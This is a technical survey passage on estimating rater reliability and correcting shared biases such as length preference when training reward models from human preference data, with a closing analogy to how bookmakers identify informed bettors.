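### Several votes on the same comparison

When several raters judge each comparison, a modeler can estimate their reliability before training a language model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called RGPO in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They apply Dawid and Skene's model to votes for the first answer, the second answer or a tie, and estimate a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater.

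The expectation step multiplies how common each true answer is by the probability of each rater's vote given that answer. Suppose that rater 1 from the earlier example prefers answer A and the other two raters prefer B. Rater 1's vote multiplies the odds on A by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The other two votes divide them by 4 and 2.33, which leaves a 49% chance that A is better. A majority vote would favor B two to one, even though the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

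The maximization step then recalculates each confusion matrix, counting every vote in proportion to these probabilities. When the estimates settle, RGPO keeps the most probable label for each comparison, discards the comparisons labeled as ties, and trains on the rest. It gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree, but the weights range only from 0.5 for an even split to at most 1 for a unanimous vote, so no comparison counts more than twice as much as another.

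Huang and colleagues combined RGPO with each of three training methods, including DPO, on two language models and two datasets. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all 12 cases, by 0.1 to 11.7 points. The largest gain came in a case where training on the ordinary labels had damaged the model. With DPO and Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, the win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, results improved in ten cases and got slightly worse in two.

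Most of the improvement seems to come from the inferred labels. On MultiPref with Llama-3-8B, removing the reliability estimates left a win rate of 35.8%, hardly better than plain DPO, while removing only the weights left 37.5%. But some of the gain may come from dropping close calls. RGPO judged 29% of MultiPref comparisons to be ties, compared with 12% under a simple combination of votes, so it trained on considerably fewer pairs. Removing the comparisons about which raters had said they were least confident raised the win rate only to 36.1%. A stricter test would drop the same number of pairs using the vote split alone.

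The second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity. They treated all the labels listed third, for example, as the work of one rater. They found different scoring patterns at different positions, but if many people contributed to each position, the resulting scores don't describe any individual's reliability.

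RGPO and RE-PO also score MultiPref's 227 raters very differently. Most of RE-PO's reliability scores are close to 1, with a tail of lower ones, and the peak moves with the starting value. RGPO's scores average 0.65, partly because it averages a rater's accuracy over three kinds of comparisons: those where the first answer is better, those where the second is better, and true ties. A rater who ignores the answers therefore scores 0.33. One who always finds the better answer but never calls a tie scores 0.67, so a developer who dropped everyone below 0.7 would lose that rater.

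A low score may also be a poor measure of the rater's reliability. Huang and colleagues traced the scores below 0.4 on MultiPref mainly to people who had labeled very few comparisons. With too few votes, the three-rater calculation can produce an accuracy above 100%. A method that keeps accuracies between 0 and 100% will return plausible-looking numbers from the same inadequate data.

### Allowing for difficult comparisons

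Assuming independent errors is unrealistic even when no rater is biased, because some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose half the comparisons are easy, so that everyone gets 95% of them right, and the other half are so close that everyone guesses. Each rater's true accuracy is then 72.5%. Raters agree 90.5% of the time on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, or about 70% overall. From this agreement rate, the three-rater formula estimates each rater's accuracy at 82%, which is too high because the raters tend to be right on the same comparisons.

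GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each item its own difficulty. The chance that a rater labels an item correctly is $\sigma(a_k b_i)$, where $a_k$ is the rater's expertise and $b_i$, which is always positive, is larger for easier items. Expertise can be zero for a guesser or negative for someone who is systematically wrong. GLAD uses EM to estimate $a_k$, $b_i$ and the true labels together.

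In the scaled model of preferences, the probability of choosing the better answer has the same form, $\sigma(\beta_k|\Delta|)$, with the size of the reward gap in place of GLAD's $b_i$. A comparison is easy when one answer is much better than the other. The modeler doesn't need to estimate a separate difficulty for every pair, because the answers' rewards determine it.

Shejole and colleagues developed an EM method called BoRaEM for fitting the scaled model. The logistic function makes it awkward to solve for the rewards and reliabilities directly. They introduce an extra hidden variable for each comparison, which turns the calculation into a weighted least-squares problem. If $d_i$ is the current reward of the answer the rater chose minus the reward of the one rejected, the update for reliability is

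$$\beta_k = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is a weight of at most 1/4 that the expectation step recalculates each time. Suppose a rater makes four choices between answers whose rewards differ by 1, and goes with the current rewards in three of them. BoRaEM starts everyone at 0.8. Leaving aside a stabilizing term that pulls reliability toward zero, the first update gives 1.05, and repeated updates settle at 1.10, the value at which the model predicts agreement 75% of the time. A rater who agreed twice and disagreed twice would get zero. BoRaEM then holds the reliabilities fixed, solves a set of linear equations for the rewards, and repeats.

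On real data, BoRaEM gave only a small benefit over plain Bradley–Terry. The largest test used 250,249 judgments by 4,091 workers about which of two photographed people was older, scored against their actual ages. Plain Bradley–Terry ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly and BoRaEM 79.21%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed checks with large age gaps, which left little for a reliability model to fix. On a smaller set of judgments about reading difficulty, plain Bradley–Terry scored 68.0%, BoRaEM 69.6% and the older Crowd-BT 70.0%.

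The difference between BoRaEM and plain Bradley–Terry was much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers to the photograph data. Some clicked at random, some always favored one side, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the share of bad workers rose to 44%, plain Bradley–Terry became much less accurate, while BoRaEM stayed accurate.

Estimating reliability can also make the results worse. In simulations without adversarial workers, plain Bradley–Terry beat BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when there were few comparisons, because the reliability models had to estimate hundreds of additional numbers from the same data. A developer with only a few labels per rater may get better results by pooling them.

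BoRaEM's mathematical guarantees are limited too. Each cycle improves the fit, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best overall. Shejole and colleagues show that the maximization step comes close to its own optimum, but only if all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The reward gap between two answers is then at most 0.2, so even an ideal rater picks the better answer no more than 55% of the time.

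### What overlapping raters determine

These methods find rewards and reliabilities that fit the choices, but other values might fit equally well. Hosseini and colleagues settle this question for the scaled model, which they use in their robot-training method, TriTrust-PBRL. Their theorem has two conditions, both of which leave out pure guessers:

- A chain of comparisons has to connect every answer to every other.
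- A chain of shared comparisons has to connect every rater to every other, and the two answers in each shared comparison must differ in reward.

If both conditions hold, any other rewards $r'$ and reliabilities $\beta'$ that predict the same choices must have the form

$$r' = a\,r + b, \qquad \beta_k' = \beta_k / a$$

for some number $b$ and some number $a$ other than zero. The choices therefore determine everything except the offset $b$, the scale of $a$ and its sign.

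In this example, two raters judge the same pair. Rater 1 prefers A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a product of reliability and reward gap of 1. Rater 2 prefers A 62% of the time, a product of 0.5, so rater 2 is half as reliable. Rater 2 also prefers C to B 82% of the time, a product of 1.5. For rater 1, the product would be 3, so the gap between C and B is three times the gap between A and B. If the raters had no comparison in common, the 82% could equally reflect a small gap judged by a reliable rater or a large gap judged by an unreliable one.

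Identification assumes unlimited data, so the theorem treats these percentages as known. In practice, a rater usually judges a given pair only once, and in many preference datasets no two raters judge the same pair. Hosseini and colleagues gave each rater separate comparisons in their tests, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Those raters were linked only through the shared reward model, which was trained on all their labels.

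The modeler can safely fix the offset and the scale by convention, but the sign matters because an AI trained on reversed rewards would pursue the worst outcomes instead of the best. The three-rater calculation had the same ambiguity, since it could not distinguish accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% from accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

### How the majority chooses the sign

Both signs fit the data equally well, so the training procedure determines which one the modeler gets. TriTrust-PBRL starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater, so its first step is close to that of an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. If reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, that step moves the rewards in the right direction. The method then raises trust in raters who agree with the learned rewards and lowers it, eventually below zero, for those who disagree. These changes reinforce the initial direction,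 whether or not it was correct.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on simulated data where they knew the true reward. The table shows how often the learned reward had the right orientation over 200 runs with four raters. For comparison, it includes a version that began with large random rewards.

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
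| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With one reliable rater and three adversaries, the method that starts from zero fails every time because it finds the majority's orientation as consistently as before, and the majority is now adversarial. The random start does worse in the first two rows because it favors an arbitrary direction before any ratings are used, and the method then treats raters who agree with that direction as reliable. Starting rewards of moderate size, like those of a typical new network, did little harm.

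The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, guessing and adversarial raters in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method found the right orientation about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered adversaries. With equal numbers, it did about as well as chance, and with more adversaries it settled on the reversed reward. The number of guessers made little difference except near a tie.

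Adversaries distort the vote margin more than guessers do. If each of ten raters judges 256 comparisons with a true reward gap of 1, a reliable rater chooses the better answer about 187 times and the worse one 69 times, a margin of 118 in the right direction. An adversary has the same margin in the wrong direction and cancels one reliable rater. A guesser's margin averages zero and typically differs from it by about 16 votes. With two reliable raters, one adversary and seven guessers, the expected margin is 118 in the right direction. The seven guessers together typically shift it by about 42 votes, and rarely by enough to reverse it. Replacing two of the guessers with adversaries reverses the expected margin.

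Later training further reduces the guessers' influence. Each update to a rater's trust depends on whether that rater's choices agree with the learned reward gaps. A guesser's choices don't, so on average each update moves the guesser's trust toward zero.

Hosseini and colleagues require a "reliable majority", which means that reliable raters must outnumber adversaries, though they can be a minority of all raters. With enough data, two reliable raters among eight guessers are enough, just as Glosten and Milgrom's dealer eventually learns a share's value when most customers trade at random. Raters who favor longer answers fit neither category, because they vote like reliable raters when the better answer is longer and like adversaries when it is shorter.

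A consistent adversary can be more useful than a guesser, because the method can reverse the adversary's labels. Hosseini and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on 500 comparisons from two reliable raters and three guessers, and it earned an average reward of 263. With an adversary in place of one guesser, it earned 533. Similar replacements helped in three of the four cases they could compare, but the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. An adversary who reversed only half of the judgments didn't help, because those labels carried no information and the method ignored them.

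TriTrust-PBRL also clearly helped in other robot tasks. In one, a simulated robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four raters was adversarial. An existing method that trusted all raters equally almost never succeeded, while TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. A robot trained directly on the true reward succeeded every time.

Few human raters deliberately choose the worse answer, so a strongly negative score more likely means that someone misread the instructions or wants something different. Reversing the labels is justified in the first case but not in the second, where Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could override a legitimate minority view. This would be harsher on that minority than the outlier removal that Coyne criticizes, because the method would count each of their votes as support for the answer they rejected.

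## Separating quality from a bias most raters share

Scoring raters by agreement recovers each rater's accuracy when their mistakes are independent, but it can rank less accurate raters above more accurate ones when most raters follow the same cue. Suppose an expert picks the better answer 90% of the time, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to answer length. Two other raters always pick the longer answer, which is better in 40% of comparisons.

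| Raters | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and either length rater | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 | −0.16 |
| The two length raters | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three-rater formula gives each length rater an edge of 1, or 100% accuracy, and the expert an edge of −0.16, or 42% accuracy. A method that reverses the labels of raters who score below 50% would therefore reverse the expert's labels. The formula also allows the opposite signs, which would make the length raters always wrong and the expert right 58% of the time, but that solution is also far from the truth.

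A few anchor comparisons, which are pairs whose better answer the modeler already knows, would expose the problem. On 20 such pairs, the expert typically gets 18 right and the length raters get 8. The anchors must include pairs in which the longer answer is worse. If the longer answer is better in every anchor, the length raters get them all right and look more reliable than the expert.

### Two explanations for the same votes

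The problem isn't specific to the three-rater formula. Suppose that rater $k$'s log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B are

$$\alpha_k \Delta + \gamma_k c$$

where Δ is the reward gap and $c$ is the cue gap, such as the difference in length. Here $\alpha_k$ is how strongly the rater responds to quality, like $\beta_k$ in the scaled model, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly the rater responds to the cue. Now pick any number $m$, add $m$ times the cue to every answer's reward, and lower each rater's $\gamma_k$ by $\alpha_k m$:

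$$\alpha_k(\Delta + mc) + (\gamma_k - \alpha_k m)\,c = \alpha_k\Delta + \gamma_k c$$

The log-odds are unchanged, so every vote is as probable as before. The modeler can't determine which $m$ is right, even with unlimited labels.

For example, suppose the expert has an $\alpha$ of 2 and no bias, while a typical crowd rater has an $\alpha$ of 1 and a $\gamma$ of 2 in favor of longer answers. Suppose also that when two answers differ in length, they differ by one unit.

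| Comparison | Expert picks A | Crowd rater picks A | True reward gap | Reward gap with m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, B is longer | 88% | 27% | 1 | −1 |
| Equally good, A is longer | 50% | 88% | 0 | 2 |
| A is better, same length | 88% | 73% | 1 | 1 |

With $m = 2$, the crowd rater is unbiased, length is part of quality, and the expert is strongly biased against long answers ($\gamma = -4$). This explanation fits the votes as well as the true one. A language model trained on the last column would learn to write longer, worse answers.

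*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a version of this result for DPO. It builds on BARP, which adds each rater's bias to the reward gap. The modeler declares an attribute in advance, such as being long or containing a list, and the method estimates each rater's bias toward it. The model assumes that all raters are equally sensitive to quality. If all the raters are linked by comparisons between responses that differ in the attribute, the votes determine how much more biased one rater is than another. They don't determine the average bias, because the attribute might really make a response better.

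Comparisons between two long answers or two short ones don't involve length, so they can rank the answers within each group. But the votes can't show how the long answers compare in quality with the short ones, because a shared preference for length would raise all the long answers together.

Training magnifies any bias in the reward. A shared bias of 0.5 makes raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. If the reward includes that bias, training with a drift penalty of strength 0.1 multiplies the model's odds of giving the longer answer by $e^{5}$, or about 148.

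What we can learn from labels also depends on how we assume people choose. FactorBT's mixture of quality judgments and cue-following rules out this exact exchange between reward and bias only because it assumes a particular form for the noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such assumptions matter when people compare clips of behavior. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding toward a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. A model that adds up the rewards within each clip predicts that people prefer the first, while a model based on the quality of the driver's decisions predicts that they prefer the second. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by the quality of the decisions, unlimited choices identify a reward with the same best behavior as the true one.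 The usual sum-of-rewards model lacks this guarantee in several settings.

### What two anchors settle

A comparison between two answers of equal quality but different cues can serve as an anchor that determines $m$. The second comparison in the table is an example. If the modeler knows that its two answers are equally good, the reward gap has to be 0, which happens only when $m = 0$.

The sign and scale of the rewards remain undetermined, as in the scaled model. A second anchor determines the sign if the modeler knows which of its answers is better.

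With these two facts, the modeler can correct the crowd rater's votes instead of discarding them. The rater's log-odds in the first comparison are −1. The bias contributes −2, so quality contributes 1, which is the true gap. This correction would recover nothing from the length raters in the opening example, because they don't respond to quality at all.

Two anchors are enough only in an ideal case, with unlimited votes and a single cue. Each additional cue requires another anchor of equal quality. When Ferrara and colleagues planted two biases in a dataset and corrected for one, the correction removed only part of that bias and left the other in place. Votes are also limited in practice. If a crowd rater judges 100 equal-quality pairs that differ by one unit of length, the estimate of that rater's $\gamma$ is typically off by about 0.3.

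Answers that are equally good but differ in length are hard to find. A modeler could pad an answer with redundant phrases, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, but a reader may reasonably judge the padded version worse. If each unit of added length makes the answer worse by 0.2 and the modeler treats the two versions as equal, the learned reward will be 0.2 too high for every unit of length. Using two valid proofs of different lengths avoids the padding, but someone still has to decide whether the extra explanation makes the longer proof better.

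Raters also have to treat anchors like any other comparison. If they recognize the anchors as a test, they may read more carefully than usual. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also hypothesize that a rater's judgment changes during a session. If so, anchors given at the start would measure a bias that no longer holds two hours later. Spreading the anchors unannounced through the session reduces both problems.

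### When raters can reveal an unknown cue

So far the modeler knew which cue to worry about. The modeler needs to know this in advance if all raters weigh quality and the cue in the same proportion, because nothing in the data then suggests that a cue is involved. For example, a group made up only of the crowd raters in the table votes exactly like a group of unbiased raters whose reward gap is $\Delta + 2c$, so a single reward fits all their votes.

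Adding the expert changes this, because no single reward fits both the expert and the crowd. With enough votes on the same comparisons, the modeler can tell that two separate influences affect the votes without knowing what they are. The anchors then show which combination of the two is quality. For example, the crowd has a preference on the equal-quality anchor but the expert doesn't, so the reward must follow the expert. The modeler needs no more anchors for one hidden cue than for one known cue.

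*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of variation to combine scores from AI judges. It assumes the scores depend on both true quality and hidden influences that several judges share, such as a preference for wordy answers. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced errors by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining scores.

For one version of the method, Zhao and colleagues prove that the hidden influences can be recovered, except for their signs and which influence is which. The proof assumes that the influences are independent, differ in strength and affect the judges in orthogonal ways. Orthogonal here means that the product of each judge's responses to quality and to the bias, adjusted for noise, adds up to zero across all judges. If every judge responds positively to quality, the bias must therefore push some judges one way and some the other. A bias that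 most judges share in one direction violates orthogonality unless the biased judges ignore quality altogether, as the length raters in the opening example do.

Even when the method recovers the influences, the modeler has to decide which one is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the one that accounts for the most shared variation across judges. Among nine of the crowd raters and one expert from the table, that would be length, which contributes almost three times as much shared variation as quality if length gaps and reward gaps vary equally. When this default may fail, they suggest using a small set of human-rated items, which amounts to using anchors.

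Most preference datasets have too little overlap between raters for this approach, so a modeler who can't collect more votes will usually have to specify the suspected cues in advance.

### Other ways to fix the missing quantity

Modelers without anchors can make other assumptions. Each of those in the table determines $m$, but the votes can't test any of them.

| What the modeler relies on | What has to be true |
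|---|---|
| Raters believed to be unbiased | They ignore the cue when judging these answers |
| Adding or removing the cue at random | The change doesn't affect quality |
| The starting model's habits | The model already uses the cue as often as it should |
| Biases that cancel across raters | Biases in favor of the cue are as strong overall as biases against it |
| No link between cue and quality | Better answers don't tend to be longer |

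Trusting a group of experts is the simplest option. If they have no bias, their votes give the reward gaps directly, and the modeler can measure other raters' bias by comparing their votes with the experts'. But developers usually choose experts for their knowledge, and a cardiologist may still prefer a well-formatted answer. If the expert in the table had a $\gamma$ of 0.5, the learned reward would add 0.25 too much for each unit of length.

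An experiment can measure how strongly a cue affects raters. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that, to a passive observer, a biased user in one environment can look identical to an unbiased user in a rescaled one. A developer can instead randomize the cue, for example by showing some raters an answer with bullets and others the same answer without them. Any difference in votes is then due to the bullets, but raters may be right to prefer bullets if the formatting makes the answer easier to use.

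Sycophancy requires a different experiment, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that raters can favor agreement on both sides of the same debate, so even a dataset with questions balanced between the sides can teach a reward model that agreement is good. A developer could instead show the same factual answer to a user who has stated the correct view and to one who has stated the opposite. The answer is equally accurate both times, so a difference in votes measures the preference for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also predicts that if the bias comes from people wanting to hear their own views, it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers. A developer could test this by having other people judge a random half of the conversations.

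By default, Ferrara and colleagues use the starting model as the baseline for how often the attribute should appear. Their method starts with all biases at zero, and in their experiments it assigns the shared preference to the raters' bias terms instead of the reward. The trained model then uses the attribute about as often as the starting model did. The developer can also set a target, such as using the attribute in half of all answers. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative and say that the labels do not determine it.

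One test used answers signed with first names that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated raters favored some names over others. The starting model used the favored kind of signature half the time, and plain DPO raised this to 96%. BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift. The planted biases had a known size, so this test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. On MultiPref, where the raters were real people, BA-DPO removed about half of the increase in answer length that DPO causes, with no loss in quality as judged afterward. Nobody knows how much of that increase was a mistake, so it is unclear whether removing half was too little or too much.

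The amount of bias that training removes also depends on how the method stores the biases, because this affects how quickly the average bias changes. If each rater has a separate bias term, gradient descent moves the average more slowly by a factor equal to the number of raters. Adding a term for the average solves this without changing which biases the method can represent.

Modelers can also ask raters to predict how others will vote, which provides information that the votes themselves don't contain.

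### Whether simplicity can choose the right explanation

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. If most raters share a bias, this preference can favor their error. For example, in a group of nine crowd raters and the one expert from the table, nine people are biased under the true explanation, but only the expert is biased under the explanation with $m = 2$. A modeler who prefers as few biased raters as possible will choose the second explanation and train on length.

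Penalizing large biases isn't much better. Minimizing the sum of the squared $\gamma_k$ gives a best $m$ of about 1.38. In the first comparison, the learned reward gap is then −0.38 instead of 1, which still favors the longer, worse answer. Standard techniques for preventing overfitting often include such a penalty, so a modeler could introduce this assumption without noticing.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) make a more general argument about inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behavior and includes all the person's biases. For any reward function and any behavior, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, so an observer who knows everything the person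 would ever do still can't tell which reward function is right.

They then ask whether simplicity would help, and measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very simple:

- The person has no goals and follows a fixed script.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they always succeed.
- The person's goal is to avoid doing exactly what they do, and they always fail.

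Any of these can be written as a program for the person's behavior plus a few extra lines. Every explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also adds very little length, so the explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. Under the second absurd explanation, whatever raters choose is good, which is close to what plain Bradley–Terry training assumes for preference data.

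Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

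The conjecture is open to doubt. A sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior. If people act on goals distorted by biases, the shortest program for their behavior may have to contain both the goals and the biases. The argument could also wrongly imply that physicists can't make progress by looking for simple laws. Physics has absurd explanations too, such as a "law" that lists every event in history, which needs only a few lines more than the shortest program that generates those events.

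However, physicists mainly need to predict events. All the explanations of a person predict the same behavior and differ only in how they divide it into goals and mistakes, and that division is what matters for training an AI. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. A preference for simplicity could favor the sensible explanation over its opposite by at most a few lines of code, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language. People's statements about their own mistakes could help, but the modeler then has to decide when to believe them.

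Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about goals or rationality that observation can't supply. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. In a model of raters, an anchor of equal quality serves as the normative assumption that extra length alone adds no value.

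Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a neural network could infer agents' rewards from their behavior under modest assumptions. The simulated agents moved around small grids toward rewards, and some had biases such as shortsightedness or overconfidence. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner could earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

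| What the method assumes | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67% |
| The agent makes only random errors | 80% |
| The rewards in some tasks are known | 90% |
| The agent is close to perfect, with biases to be learned | 86% |
| Nothing about how good the agent is | 3% |

The last two rows use the same learning procedure, but in one the network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and in the other it started from scratch, where the method earned almost nothing. The third row corresponds to anchors, since the method learned the biases from 7,000 examples with known rewards before it inferred the rewards in 1,000 others.

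These results support Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that assumptions are necessary, but suggest that rather weak ones can be enough. Shah and colleagues had to assume that an agent has the same biases in every task, which they consider a strong assumption for people. The neural network also introduced errors. When the agent planned perfectly, an exact planning model recovered 98% of the maximum reward, compared with about 87% for the learned models.

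### Anchor labels for models of disagreement

Some reward models predict how much raters disagree about an answer as well as how good it is. They give each answer an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

Doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves this unchanged, as does adding a constant to every $r$. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix both quantities by adding two labels to individual answers. One label says whether the answer exceeds a low quality threshold $\tau_1$, and the other whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$. If the answer exceeds them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, then

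$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If it passes the lower threshold 98% of the time instead, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation falls to 1, so people disagree less about it.

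The two threshold probabilities determine $r$ and $s$ without any comparisons, so the method depends heavily on where the anchor labels come from. Existing datasets rarely contain such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model, Skywork, or with DeepSeek's V4 models as judges. If the source favors long answers, its labels will place long answers above the thresholds, and the new reward model will inherit the bias. The method therefore solves the problem of scale but removes a shared bias only if the anchor labels are free of it.

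The anchors improved most of the test results. A reward model trained on MultiPref with anchor labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for plain Bradley–Terry and 73.2% for the same model without anchors. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with human preferences, it scored slightly lower than plain Bradley–Terry, 58.2% compared with 59.3%. Some of the gain on RewardBench may come from information about good answers in the stronger AI models' labels, rather than from separating quality from disagreement. Half of the anchor labels gave nearly the same accuracy as all of them, so a developer who paid experts for the labels instead might need fewer.

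### Correcting a biased teacher with a small trusted set

Developers can also use a small trusted dataset to correct a large biased one, without identifying the cue behind the bias. Suppose an AI teacher labels 10,000 comparisons and picks the longer answer 70% of the time. On 100 other comparisons, labeled by both the teacher and trusted experts, the teacher picks the longer answer 72% of the time and the experts 45%. Subtracting the 27-point difference from 70% gives an estimate that experts would pick the longer answer in 43% of the large dataset.

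Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this correction to the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model. Write $g_n$ for the gradient from the $n$ trusted labels, $g_n^f$ for the gradient from the teacher's labels on the same comparisons, and $g_N^f$ for the gradient from the teacher's labels on the large dataset. Their method uses

$$\hat g = g_n^f + a\,(g_n - g_n^f) + b\,(g_N^f - g_n^f)$$

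The number $a$ controls how much of the teacher's bias the correction removes. At $a = 1$, it removes all of the bias on average, as earlier methods do, but the result is noisy because it relies on few trusted labels. More labels from the teacher can't reduce that noise below a certain level. With $B$ for the size of the teacher's bias and $S$ for the part of the trusted labels' variance that the teacher's labels can't predict, the best choice for a very large dataset is

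$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

If $S$ is 1 and there are 50 trusted labels, $a$ is 0.33 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.93 for a bias of 0.5. With 1,000 trusted labels, $a$ is 0.91 even for a bias of 0.1. ABC-Align adjusts $a$ and $b$ automatically during training.

Most of its tests on language models used teachers whose labels the researchers had flipped at random, so they provide little evidence about shared bias. A more relevant test used other reward models as teachers, which disagreed with the human labels mainly over features such as wordiness and formatting. Trusted labels made up 5% of the data. The table shows how often each method's reward model picked the preferred answer in new comparisons.

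| Teacher | Teacher agrees with human labels | Trusted labels only | All labels, uncorrected | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained model | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher, including the untrained model in the last row. That model's labels contain no information about which answer is better, yet using them raised accuracy by five points over the trusted labels alone. Part of the gain must therefore come from something other than the information in the teacher's labels.

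The trusted labels in this test were ordinary human preferences, so Frankel and colleagues show that the method can bring an AI teacher closer to human raters, but not that it can correct a bias the raters share. To correct such a bias, a developer could treat the crowd as the teacher and use experts for the trusted set. The correction would remove what the crowd favors more than the experts do, but leave any bias the two groups have in common. The method also assumes that the trusted comparisons are drawn at random from the same kind of comparisons as the rest. If the crowd's taste for length is weaker on legal questions than on medical ones, a trusted set of medical questions could give the wrong correction for legal ones.

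A small trusted set also creates a risk that bias will accumulate over training. When $a$ is 0.33, the method leaves two thirds of the teacher's bias in the gradient. This minimizes the average error of each training step, because removing more bias would add too much noise. But noise changes direction from step to step and partly cancels, while the remaining bias pushes the model the same way every time.

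## Profiling raters as bookmakers profile customers

A developer who has anchor comparisons can also use them to score individual raters. Bookmakers have a similar problem, because they lose money to customers who know more than the odds reflect and want to identify them long before their wins and losses are conclusive.

### How bookmakers recognize informed customers

It takes many bets to judge a customer's skill from profit. Suppose a customer makes even-money bets and can expect to gain 3% of each stake. Each bet wins or loses the whole stake, so results vary widely compared with the expected gain. The expected profit reaches twice its standard error only after about 4,400 bets.

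The closing line, the final odds before the event, gives a faster answer. By then the odds reflect late news and other people's bets, so they are usually the best available estimate of each team's chances. Suppose a customer backs a team at odds that return £2.10 per £1 staked, and the odds close at £2.00. Ignoring the bookmaker's margin, the closing odds imply a 50% chance of winning, so the £1 bet had an expected return of £1.05. The customer beat the closing line by 5%, whether or not the team wins. If a customer beats the line by 3% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between bets, about 11 bets are enough to reach the same two standard errors.

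This check can mislead if the bookmaker moves the odds in response to the customer's own bets, because the customer will then seem to beat the closing line without knowing anything.

Timing is another clue, since a customer who keeps betting just before the odds move may be getting news early. An extreme case comes from Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Prosecutors allege that an Army sergeant used classified information to make thirteen trades in the week before the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, and gained about $410,000.

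A customer's choice of market can also suggest how informed they are. Qin and Yang (2026, *Polymarket-v1 Database*) found that Polymarket's forecasts were more accurate in markets with a wide gap between buying and selling prices. They attribute this to niche markets attracting informed specialists instead of casual traders. By that logic, a bookmaker should give more weight to bets from someone who bets only on an obscure league than to bets from someone who bets on the cup final.

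Bookmakers also make their own forecasts. Levitt (2003), in *How Do Markets Function*, studied prices and bets over a season of American football. Bookmakers predicted the games better than bettors did and set prices that exploited the bettors' biases. Levitt found little evidence that any bettor could systematically beat them. A good forecast keeps a bookmaker from mistaking a popular team for a strong one, but a reward learner has no independent forecast, so it needs anchors to detect when a popular answer is wrong.

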